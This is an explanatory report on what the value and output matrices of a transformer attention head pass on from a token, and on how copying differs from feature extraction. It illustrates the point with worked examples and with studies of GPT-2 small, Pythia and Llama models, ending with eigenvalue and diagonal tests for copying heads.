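# What the value matrix of an attention head takes from a token, and how to tell it from a copy

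## The parts of an attention head and what each one does

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. For each position in a text, the head gathers information from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the model's running representation of the position. It uses four matrices of learned numbers. The query and key matrices determine how much weight the head gives each position it reads from. The value matrix determines what the head takes from those positions, and the output matrix determines what it adds to the representation.

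The value matrix of an attention head passes on only a narrow projection of what a position holds. That projection may carry the word itself, one property of the word, or something that has little to do with the word. People often describe heads as copying words from one position to another, and many heads do behave that way. Finding out what a particular head passes on is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers.

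Most of this research starts from the description of attention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues rewrote the standard equations in an equivalent form that separates which tokens a head attends to from what it takes from them. They say that much of the algebra was implicit in earlier work, and that their contribution was to use it for reverse engineering.

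### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the usual example in this field, is an OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and 124 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), for example, uses its attention heads as a test case.

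The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the column for each token in the text and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result, which has 768 numbers per position in GPT-2 small, is the first state of the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its first state and everything the layers have added so far. In GPT-2 small each layer consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on every position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

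Because of all this adding, the vector at the position of "Mary" soon holds much more than information about "Mary". Elhage and colleagues avoid the older name "embedding" for these vectors partly because they believe the residual stream often has dimensions set aside for information about other tokens. A head can therefore take information from a position without taking any about the token there.

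This report treats vectors as columns, so W_O W_V x means applying W_V to x first, then W_O. Much of the literature uses row vectors instead. For example, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the same product as x W_V W_O in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

| Symbol | Shape in GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | embedding: token to residual stream |
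| x_j | 768 | residual stream at position j |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 each | query, key and value matrices of one head |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | output matrix of one head |
| A | n × n for a text of n tokens | attention pattern of one head |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | where the head looks |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | what the head writes for what it attends to |
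| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | unembedding: residual stream to logits |

The width of the residual stream, 768, is d_model. The width of a single head, 64, is d_head.

### One head, step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small supplies a missing name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Consider one head at the final "to", which is position i.

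The head multiplies the residual stream at "to" by W_Q to get a query q_i of 64 numbers. It multiplies the residual stream at every visible position j by W_K to get a key k_j, also of 64 numbers. The score of position j is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of 64. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this division in *Attention Is All You Need*. They reasoned that a dot product of d independent terms with variance 1 has variance d, and that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. Positions after i get a score of minus infinity, so the head cannot use them. The softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are row i of the attention pattern A, and saying that a head "attends to" position j means only that A_ij is large. In three late heads that Wang and colleagues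 call name movers, the weight from the last position to the correct name averages 0.59.

What the head takes comes next. At each position it computes a value vector:

v_j = W_V x_j

The value vector has 64 numbers, while x_j has 768. A linear map from 768 dimensions to 64 must send at least 704 independent directions to zero, so the head does not pass on whatever x_j contains along those directions. This does not rule out copying, because 64 numbers are enough to tell 50,257 tokens apart. The value vector does not depend on i, so every later position that attends to "Mary" receives the same v_j, scaled by its attention weight.

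The head then averages the value vectors with the attention weights,

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

so that with a weight of 0.59 on "Mary", r_i is 0.59 times the value vector of "Mary" plus small amounts of the others. Finally the output matrix maps this back to 768 numbers, W_O r_i, and the model adds them to the residual stream at "to".

The equations leave out two details of GPT-2. First, the model normalises x_j before it enters a head by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by one number, which changes how strongly a position contributes but not the vector's direction. Second, GPT-2 adds a constant vector b_V to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this adds the same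 W_O b_V to the output wherever the head attends, so it carries no information about the text.

### Twelve heads, one sum

"Attention Is All You Need" describes a model whose layers each run eight heads in parallel. Each layer joins the eight result vectors end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix. This matrix seems to mix the heads together, so they don't appear to be independent.

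Elhage and colleagues point out that it does not. In GPT-2 small the joint output matrix is 768 × 768. Cut it into twelve blocks of 64 columns and call them W_O^1 to W_O^12. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

[W_O^1, W_O^2, …, W_O^12] (r^1; r^2; …; r^12) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^12 r^12

where the semicolons mean that the vectors stand on top of each other. Each block touches only the result of its own head. Joining the results and multiplying once is faster on the hardware, which is why software does it that way, but the outcome is the same as if each head had its own output matrix and added to the residual stream alone. GPT-2 small thus has 144 heads, and it makes sense to ask of each one what it takes and what it writes.

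### Where to look and what to take

Putting the steps together for one head gives

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The second equality holds because W_O is linear and can move inside the sum. Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once with the tensor product ⊗, where the left factor mixes positions and the right factor acts on the vector at each position. Computing values is Id ⊗ W_V (Id is the identity, meaning "leave this side alone"), averaging is A ⊗ Id, and the output step is Id ⊗ W_O. Multiplying the left factors together and the right factors together yields

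h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The query and key matrices likewise matter only through their product, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, because the score of position j is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j divided by 8. The head's four matrices therefore reduce to two, W_QK and W_OV. W_QK affects the output only by producing the attention pattern. W_OV determines what the head writes for each position it attends to, without affecting the pattern.

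A thought experiment from the same paper illustrates this separation. Suppose we run the model on a text, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model again with the recorded patterns instead of computing them. In the second run, the query and key matrices do nothing and each head is a fixed linear map, so doubling a component of x_j doubles that component's contribution to the head's output. In a model built only from attention layers, ignoring normalisation, even the final logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. GPT-2 small also has feed-forward networks, which are not linear, so in GPT-2 small the result holds for each head but not for the whole model.

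The separation can cause the model to make errors. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained, a head could attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" and "bay", which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

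The two halves of a head are related despite this separation, because training adjusts them together. If a head attends almost only to names, training has put little pressure on what its W_OV does to a comma, but an analysis of W_OV alone will still give a result for commas.

A head in a later layer applies its W_V to a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. If head 1 moves information from "Mary" to the next position and head 2 reads it from there, their combined effect is the product W_OV^2 W_OV^1, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

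### Why the value matrix means little on its own

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M. Replace W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M^-1. The head's output does not change, because

(W_O M^-1)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

M could swap the first two coordinates of the value vector, rotate all 64 of them, or make the vector ten times longer. So the seventh number in a value vector has no fixed meaning, and comparing the lengths of value vectors between two heads is uninformative. Elhage and colleagues describe value vectors as having no privileged basis. In the feed-forward network, by contrast, a rotation would change the result because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

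*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, where M multiplies by a constant c. The head's output is unchanged, but the gradients for W_V and W_O scale in opposite directions. A ranking of heads by the size of these gradients can therefore change even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

The set of directions that W_V sends to zero does not change with the basis, because an invertible M cannot bring back what W_V has removed. W_OV sends the same set to zero, as long as W_O has full rank, and it also shows where the remaining directions end up. The product is therefore the right object for analysis, since studying it loses nothing. No one would run a model with the product multiplied out, because it has 589,824 entries, against 98,304 for the two factors.

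Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that in plain multi-head attention with full-rank matrices and a distinct W_QK for each head, two sets of weights compute the same function only if they match after a change of basis inside each head and a reordering of the heads. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this puts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, so the query and key side has a different matrix for every distance between two positions. The rotation doesn't affect the values, so W_OV remains a single matrix and is easier to study than the query and key side.

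### When several heads share one value matrix

GPT-2 small gives every head its own value matrix, but *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant design in modern large language models. This design divides the heads into groups, and the heads in a group share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to save time during text generation, when a model has to load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new token. In the paper's test on T5 XXL, a Google model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on summarisation, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

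Each head in a group keeps its own query matrix and its own output matrix. On the value side, then, only W_O is separate, and the value-output matrix of head h in group g is W_O^h W_V^g. All heads in the group draw on the same small set of dimensions, and what distinguishes them is where they look and what they write. The freedom to change basis shrinks accordingly. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that a group has a single M for its values, which must act on all its output matrices at once. The coordinates are still arbitrary, but they are the same arbitrary coordinates for every head in the group. (Some experiments go further and train models with no value matrix at all.)

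### Features, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for a property, such as "plural" or "a month". Suppose the vector at position j is a sum of features, x_j = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …, where each d is a direction and each a is how strongly the property is present. Then W_OV x_j = a_1 W_OV d_1 + a_2 W_OV d_2 + …, so the matrix acts on each feature separately. It may send a direction to zero, leave it unchanged, or turn it into a different direction. How well real residual streams fit this description is an empirical question. A model may also use more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and a head that reads one feature will also partly read others.

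A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to find candidate features. It learns to write a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often many times larger than d_model. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, a decoder adds up the active entries, and training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. Researchers then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the model may not use a direction that helps to rebuild its activations.

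Ablation means removing a component's output to see what depends on it. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant, so they replaced each head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes only what varies across the set. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated random names, so averaging erased the information about which name a head was writing but kept the fact that it was writing a name. They didn't average over the original sentences because each of those repeats one of its names, and the average would have kept information about the repetition.

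## What copying means, and how extracting a feature differs from it

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head as copying an earlier token's value into the current token's residual stream, and treats the value as a compressed version of the earlier stream. This works as a first approximation, but people use "copying" for four different operations, and each requires W_OV to have different properties.

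In the most literal sense, copying a token means moving its whole vector, so the head would add x_j itself, perhaps scaled, to the residual stream at position i. This would require W_OV to be a multiple of the identity matrix, which has rank d_model (768 in GPT-2 small). But W_OV has rank at most d_head (64 in GPT-2 small), so no head can copy in this sense when d_head is smaller than d_model.

Token copying means that the head raises the probability of the token it attends to. The head only has to write something that the unembedding matrix turns into a high logit for that token, so it doesn't have to preserve x_j. Elhage and colleagues found that token copying takes up a very large share of the capacity of most heads in their one-layer models. They also found borderline cases. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without the space into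 "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph", which completes the same word but is a different token from the one attended to.

In feature copying, the head passes on one property unchanged and drops the rest. If d is the direction for that property, W_OV d = λd for some positive λ, and W_OV sends the other features to zero or nearly zero. Since d is then an eigenvector of W_OV, some tests for copying use eigenvalues. In models slightly larger than their one- and two-layer ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that "copy" a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. They concluded that copying is a more complex concept than it first appears.

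A head can also read one feature, d, and write a different one, d′, so that W_OV d = λd′. For example, it might read "plural" at a noun and write "a plural verb is due" at the position just before the verb. Feature extraction includes both this and feature copying.

A head that copies tokens also extracts a feature, because it has to read the token's identity out of a much larger vector. In practice, copying differs from other feature extraction in that the head's output alone is enough to work out which word the head attended to.

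### What the value matrix discards

The vectors that W_V sends to zero form its null space, which in GPT-2 small has at least 704 dimensions. Add any vector n from the null space to the residual stream at position j, and the value vector stays the same:

W_V (x_j + n) = W_V x_j + W_V n = W_V x_j

If the residual streams of two tokens differ only by a vector n in the null space of W_V, the head computes the same value vector for both, and W_O cannot restore the difference. The head may still attend to the two tokens differently, because n need not be in the null space of W_K.

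The 704 lost dimensions are directions, not individual coordinates. Every coordinate of x_j may affect the value vector, but certain combinations of coordinates have no effect. The loss applies only to this head, because x_j stays in the residual stream, where the other eleven heads in the layer apply their own value matrices to it. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the heads of one layer could together read every direction if the sets of directions they read did not overlap.

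### How 64 numbers can identify one of 50,257 tokens

Sixteen yes-or-no answers have 65,536 possible combinations, which is more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A value vector of 64 real numbers can therefore easily be different for every token. Copying also requires the attended token's logit to end up above all the others.

An idealised calculation shows that 64 dimensions are enough for this too. Give each token t a random vector u_t of length 1 in the head's 64 dimensions, and suppose that attending to t adds 20 × (u_s · u_t) to the logit of every token s. The attended token gets 20, because u_t · u_t = 1. For any other token, the dot product is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. The largest of the 50,256 other dot products is typically about 0.5, which adds about 10 to that token's logit. If nothing else contributes to the logits, the softmax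 gives the attended token a probability above 99%.

The rank still limits how clean the copy can be. A head that raised only the attended token and left all others unchanged would need a 50,257 × 50,257 table of effects proportional to the identity matrix. The table for a real head has rank 64 at most, so the head must also affect other tokens. In trained models similar tokens tend to have similar vectors, so much of this extra effect falls on tokens similar to the attended one. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that attending to a token also raises similar tokens, though less.

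Small vocabularies need far fewer dimensions. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a one-head transformer on sequences of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, in which the token after each plus sign is the most recent even number. Although the residual stream and the value vectors have only two dimensions, the trained model predicts the correct one of the six even numbers almost every time.

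### A worked example

Take a residual stream with five coordinates, each standing for one feature: the stem "queen", the stem "king", plural, feminine, and "plural verb due". Three words then look like this:

queens = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0)

kings = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)

king = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that real value vectors are dense. Features in a real model are also spread across multiple coordinates, but neither difference changes the arithmetic.

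Suppose the text is "The queens beside the king", and the next word should be "are" and not "is". The model makes this prediction at the last token, "king". A head at that position gives a weight of 0.7 to "queens" and 0.3 to "king" itself. If W_OV is the identity, the head writes

0.7 × (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0)

The table compares this with three heads that read less.

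| What W_OV does | queens | kings | king | Output with 0.7 on queens, 0.3 on king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0) |
| copies the stems | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| reads plural, writes "plural verb due" | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7) |
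| copies feminine | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0) |

The head that reads plural needs only one value dimension. Its W_V is the single row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and its W_O is a single column with a 1 in the fifth place. The values of "queens" and "kings" are both 1. The difference between the two words' vectors, (1, −1, 0, 1, 0), has a zero in the plural place, so it lies in the null space of W_V. If the text began "The kings" instead, with the same attention weights, this head's output would not change. The head that copies feminine does separate "queens" from "kings", but its output is the same for "kings" and "king".

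The head that copies the stems doesn't quite copy tokens, because it supports "queen" as much as "queens". To copy the exact word, it would also have to pass on the plural coordinate, but it wouldn't need all five coordinates. A head that reads only two numbers, the plural coordinate and the queen stem minus the king stem, gets (1, 1) for "queens", (0, 1) for "queen", (1, −1) for "kings" and (0, −1) for "king", which is enough to tell all four words apart.

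Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a real head that resembles the one that reads plural. They gave Pythia-1B, a 16-layer open model, pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and measured how much more probable the right verb form was than the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. One head in layer 13 carries most of the information about the subject's grammatical number to the last position. They searched its 256 value dimensions for the single direction that best carried this information. When they replaced the head's whole output with its average, the right verb's advantage shrank by 67%. Replacing only the part along that direction shrank it by 71%, and replacing the other 255 dimensions did not shrink it at all. For verb agreement, then, the head passes on what amounts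 to a single quantity, though the other dimensions may well matter on other text, since the search fitted the direction to this task.

The feminine case also has a counterpart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The paper traces how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". A piece of the layer 3 value matrix reads something like femaleness at "princess", and a piece of the output matrix writes it at "lost". Without that output piece, the model's top prediction becomes "his". For "The prince lost", the female pathway is missing, and the value piece in its place responds to both male and female contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues take this to mean that "his" is the default. The example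 above has the same layout, since "kings" has a zero for feminine and no coordinate for masculine.

This pathway is only part of the computation. A set of six pieces was enough to produce "her". But when Bushnaq and colleagues partly removed the supposedly irrelevant pieces in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability of "her" fell from 0.586 in the intact model to below 0.0005. A more robust account required 150 pieces.

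### Why each head has its own projection

The head in the example adds its output to the residual stream at "king", where the stream is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If W_OV is the identity, the sum is (0.7, 1.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0). A later layer that reads plural at this position would get 0.7, although "king" is singular. If the head instead reads plural and writes "plural verb due", the sum is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0.7), which leaves the description of "king" unchanged and stores the information about the subject in a separate coordinate.

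Mixing the words loses information even before the head adds its output. The identity's output of (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0) could also have come from weights of 0.4 on "queens", 0.3 on "queen" and 0.3 on "kings", so the sum doesn't show which noun was plural. A head that discards the stems has less to mix up, and in the example the 0.3 on "king" contributes nothing to its output.

The model of Mahajne and Moldwin shows how much it can matter where a head writes. Its head copies a token but writes a different vector from the one it read. The value vectors have as many dimensions as the residual stream, so W_V could have been the identity, but training produced a different matrix. The embeddings of the numbers mostly lie in a region where the output layers favour no particular number. The values of the even numbers line up in the same order as the zones in which the output layers predict those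 numbers, so adding an even number's value to the plus sign's vector moves it into the zone for that number.

A head that writes to separate directions can also pass on a property and an identity together. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which always attends to the previous token. When "went" comes after "John", the head's output at "went" contributes to two features. One represents that the previous token is a name, the other represents that it is a name like "John", "James" or "Joan", and neither represents "went" itself as a name.

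Separate projections also let several heads use one token in different ways. "Queens" is useful for predicting "are", for predicting "their" and for repeating the word later. If every head had the same W_OV, two heads that attended to "queens" with equal weight would write identical vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads in layer 1 of their model, most of which attend at least partly to the previous token. They found that the directions these heads read overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less, and they regard this as weak evidence that the heads take different information from the same place.

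Larger models provide stronger evidence. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two largely separate groups of heads that repeat earlier text: token heads, which copy the exact next token, and concept heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, averaging out the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens unharmed. Averaging out the token heads did the reverse. With 32 token heads averaged out, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

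In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of these heads as filters. They added up the W_OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B and applied the sum to the residual stream of single words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. The nearest word was right 47% of the time on the raw residual stream and 80% of the time after the filter. The sum of all heads' W_OV matrices did worse on capital cities and family words, so the gain depends on which heads go into the filter. A filter made from the token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The same vector thus contains both meaning and spelling, and filtering out one makes arithmetic on the other more accurate. However, these tests used groups of heads,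 so they give little evidence of how cleanly any single head separates the two.

### What a linear map cannot do

Because W_OV is linear, it cannot make the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose a later layer needs a feature "feminine plural" that is 1 for "queens" and 0 for "queen", "kings" and "king". No W_OV can write it from the coordinates in the example, because

queens − queen = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) = kings − king

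A linear map must produce the same difference for both pairs, but the new feature requires a difference of 1 for the queens and 0 for the kings.

A neuron in the feed-forward network can detect that a token is both plural and feminine, for instance by computing max(0, plural + feminine − 1). It adds the result to the residual stream, where a head in a later layer can read it like any other feature. Only a head's values are limited to linear functions. The head as a whole is not linear, because its attention weights come from a softmax.

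Verb agreement in Pythia-1B involves a similar division of work. Yao and colleagues identified ten feed-forward neurons at the subject noun that are strongly active for plural nouns and weakly active, to about the same degree, for singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The layer 13 head carries this signal to the last position, where eight more neurons influence the choice of verb form.

### Values carry context as well as words

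Except in some experimental models whose deep layers compute values from the token alone, W_V acts on everything that has accumulated at a position. Write e_j for the token's embedding, p_j for the position vector and c_1, c_2, … for the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward networks. Because W_V is linear, the value splits into one term for each:

W_V x_j = W_V e_j + W_V p_j + W_V c_1 + W_V c_2 + …

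In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use this property to divide the credit for a value among the components that contributed to it. Only the term W_V e_j comes directly from the token. In the first layer, the only other term is the one for position, but in later layers W_V e_j may be a small part of the total.

The concept heads in Llama-2-7B illustrate the difference. The word "waxwing" has three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to repeat such a word, token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, and concept heads tend to attend to the last, here "wing". Feucht and colleagues took each head's output at the position just before the repeated word and inserted it into a run that lacked the earlier occurrence. The output of a concept head raised the probability of the word's second token, "ax". The embedding of "wing" contains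 nothing about a bird whose name begins with "wax", so earlier layers must have added the meaning of the whole word at that position.

Grammatical number can also move from its noun to other words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied verb agreement in Gemma 2B. The head with the largest effect spreads its attention broadly over the sentence instead of focusing on the subject noun. In the middle layers, words after the subject, such as "that", receive information from it. The head most likely picks up the subject's number from several positions where earlier layers have left it.

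This head's output also doesn't depend on the particular word. A single direction in the output separates singular from plural subjects, and a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network promotes singular or plural verbs depending on the sign of its activation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction using English sentences. When they added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the predicted verb became plural.

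### When one head reads what another has written

Some of what accumulates at a position comes from other heads. Suppose head 1 attends from position j to position k, and head 2, in a later layer, attends from i to j. The output of head 2 at i then contains the term

A²_ij A¹_jk W_OV² W_OV¹ x_k

where the raised numbers label the heads. This is value composition, which makes the pair a virtual attention head, and it works even if head 2 gives no weight to k. (If the query or key matrix of head 2 reads the output of head 1 instead, the effect is on where head 2 attends.)

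Head 2 picks up nothing from head 1 if everything head 1 writes lies in the null space of W_V², because the product W_OV² W_OV¹ is then zero. In the example with the queens, one head wrote 0.7 for "plural verb due" at "king". A later head that reads this coordinate and attends to "king" with a weight of 0.5 passes on 0.35, although "king" is singular. A later head that reads the feminine coordinate instead picks up nothing from what the first head wrote.

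Elhage and colleagues measure the connection with a composition score, which is the size of W_OV² W_OV¹ divided by the product of the sizes of the two matrices. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the two-layer model they examined, value composition was negligible, and removing all such two-step paths hardly changed the model's performance. They expected it to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

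Some heads in GPT-2 small extract a feature in the missing-name task. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that some heads, which they call duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Other heads, which they call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"), attend from "to" to the second "John" and read this signal through their value matrices. Their output steers the name movers away from "John".

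Chen and colleagues confirmed the connection with a different method, which follows contributions through a single run without changing the model. They traced the values of the four S-inhibition heads back to earlier heads on 100 prompts. Duplicate token heads were among the contributors in 95% of cases, with a median rank of 1. Induction heads, which also detect repetition, were among the contributors in 96%, with a median rank of 2.

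The signal occupies very few dimensions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that composition scores for whole matrices were too noisy to identify the pairs of heads already known to interact. They split the W_OV of a duplicate token head in layer 3 into 64 parts that each write along a single direction, and two of these connected to the S-inhibition heads far more strongly than the rest. Adding or removing this two-dimensional signal at one of the names could change which name the model avoided. So an S-inhibition head attending to "John" takes from that position the information that the name has occurred before, which the embedding of "John" cannot contain.

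## Testing whether a head copies the tokens it attends to

Token copying is the easiest of these operations to test for, because it shows up directly in the vocabulary table W_U W_OV W_E. The entry in row s and column t is how much full attention to token t adds to the logit of token s, ignoring normalisation. The diagonal entries, where s = t, are each token's effect on its own logit. For GPT-2 small the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a sensible first test avoids computing them.

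### Eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M simply multiplies by a number λ, called its eigenvalue, so that Mv = λv. When M is the vocabulary table, v gives a weight to every token. If λ is positive, attending to tokens in those proportions raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions.

Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of such an eigenvector, very roughly, as a set of tokens that make one another more likely. The set may be narrow, such as the spellings of one word with and without a capital or a leading space, or broad, such as all plural words. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative weights, which gives two sets, such as singular and plural words. Attending to a token in one set then makes tokens in that set more likely and tokens in the other less likely.

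A table that copied every token perfectly would be a positive multiple of the identity, so all its eigenvalues would be positive. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. Elhage and colleagues found much the same in heads with freshly initialised weights, so a large surplus of positive eigenvalues comes from training.

Computing the eigenvalues takes very little work if the table stays in two factors. Let A = W_U W_O, which is 50,257 × 64, and B = W_V W_E, which is 64 × 50,257. The table is AB. Suppose ABv = λv with λ not zero, and multiply both sides by B:

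BA (Bv) = λ (Bv)

Bv cannot be zero, because then λv = A(Bv) would be zero. So λ is also an eigenvalue of BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. At least 50,193 of the table's eigenvalues are therefore zero.

A single ratio summarises the result:

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The ratio is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and near 0 if the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs a ± bi, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator. For example, a head with eigenvalues 4, 1, 2i and −2i has a ratio of 5/9, or about 0.56.

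Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, applied this ratio to a model small enough to check by hand. He calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues, though it can be negative. The model has one layer, two heads with four dimensions each and a vocabulary of eight tokens, and it solves a symbolic version of the missing-name task perfectly. One head has the eigenvalues of a pure copier, and it attends to both names and supports both. The other head has two positive eigenvalues and a complex pair with negative real parts, and its output mostly favours the correct name over the wrong one.

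With only one head, the model fails even though that head copies well. Each name raises its own logit and slightly lowers the others. But the head attends to both names about equally, so each gets a probability of about 0.5. None of the copying tests measures whether a head attends to the right token.

### Ten heads out of twelve

Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a one-layer model without feed-forward networks and found that 10 of its 12 heads copy to a significant degree. The largest entries in the expanded matrices also showed copying. In one example, a head at a dollar sign and backslash attends back to "lambda", which is how the Greek letter is written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and raises the probability of "lambda". In another, the head attends from the characters that open an HTML code back to "nbsp", the code for a non-breaking space, and raises the probability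 of "nbsp". In both cases the head attends to tokens that could plausibly come next, and its value-output matrix makes them more likely.

The same models' tables contain entries unrelated to copying. At the token "K", attending to "Israel" raises the logit of "nes", which begins to complete "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Finding this required reading the tables as well as scoring them.

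It is unclear how far the result carries over to larger models. A head in a one-layer model of this kind reads little besides token embeddings, and its output goes straight to the logits, so it has fewer ways to be useful besides copying than a head in a deeper model. Elhage and colleagues did find that every induction head in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected of heads that repeat earlier text.

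### The diagonal and the top of each column

The diagonal is a more direct measure and requires little computation. Each entry is the dot product of one row of A with one column of B, so the whole diagonal takes 50,257 dot products of 64 numbers each. In the one-layer models, most of these entries are positive.

The diagonal and the eigenvalues are linked through the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix and always equals the sum of its eigenvalues:

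Σ_t M_tt = Σ_i λ_i

The numerator of the ratio is the trace, and dividing the trace by 50,257 gives the average effect of a token on its own logit. A positive ratio therefore means that the head copies on average. Not every token has to raise its own logit, because a few tokens with very large entries can make the trace positive on their own.

Neither measure compares a token's logit with the logits of other tokens. If a head adds 1 to every logit whatever token it attends to, its table is all ones. Every diagonal entry is positive, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 50,257, and the ratio is 1, its maximum. But the head has no effect on the output probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries removes this problem.

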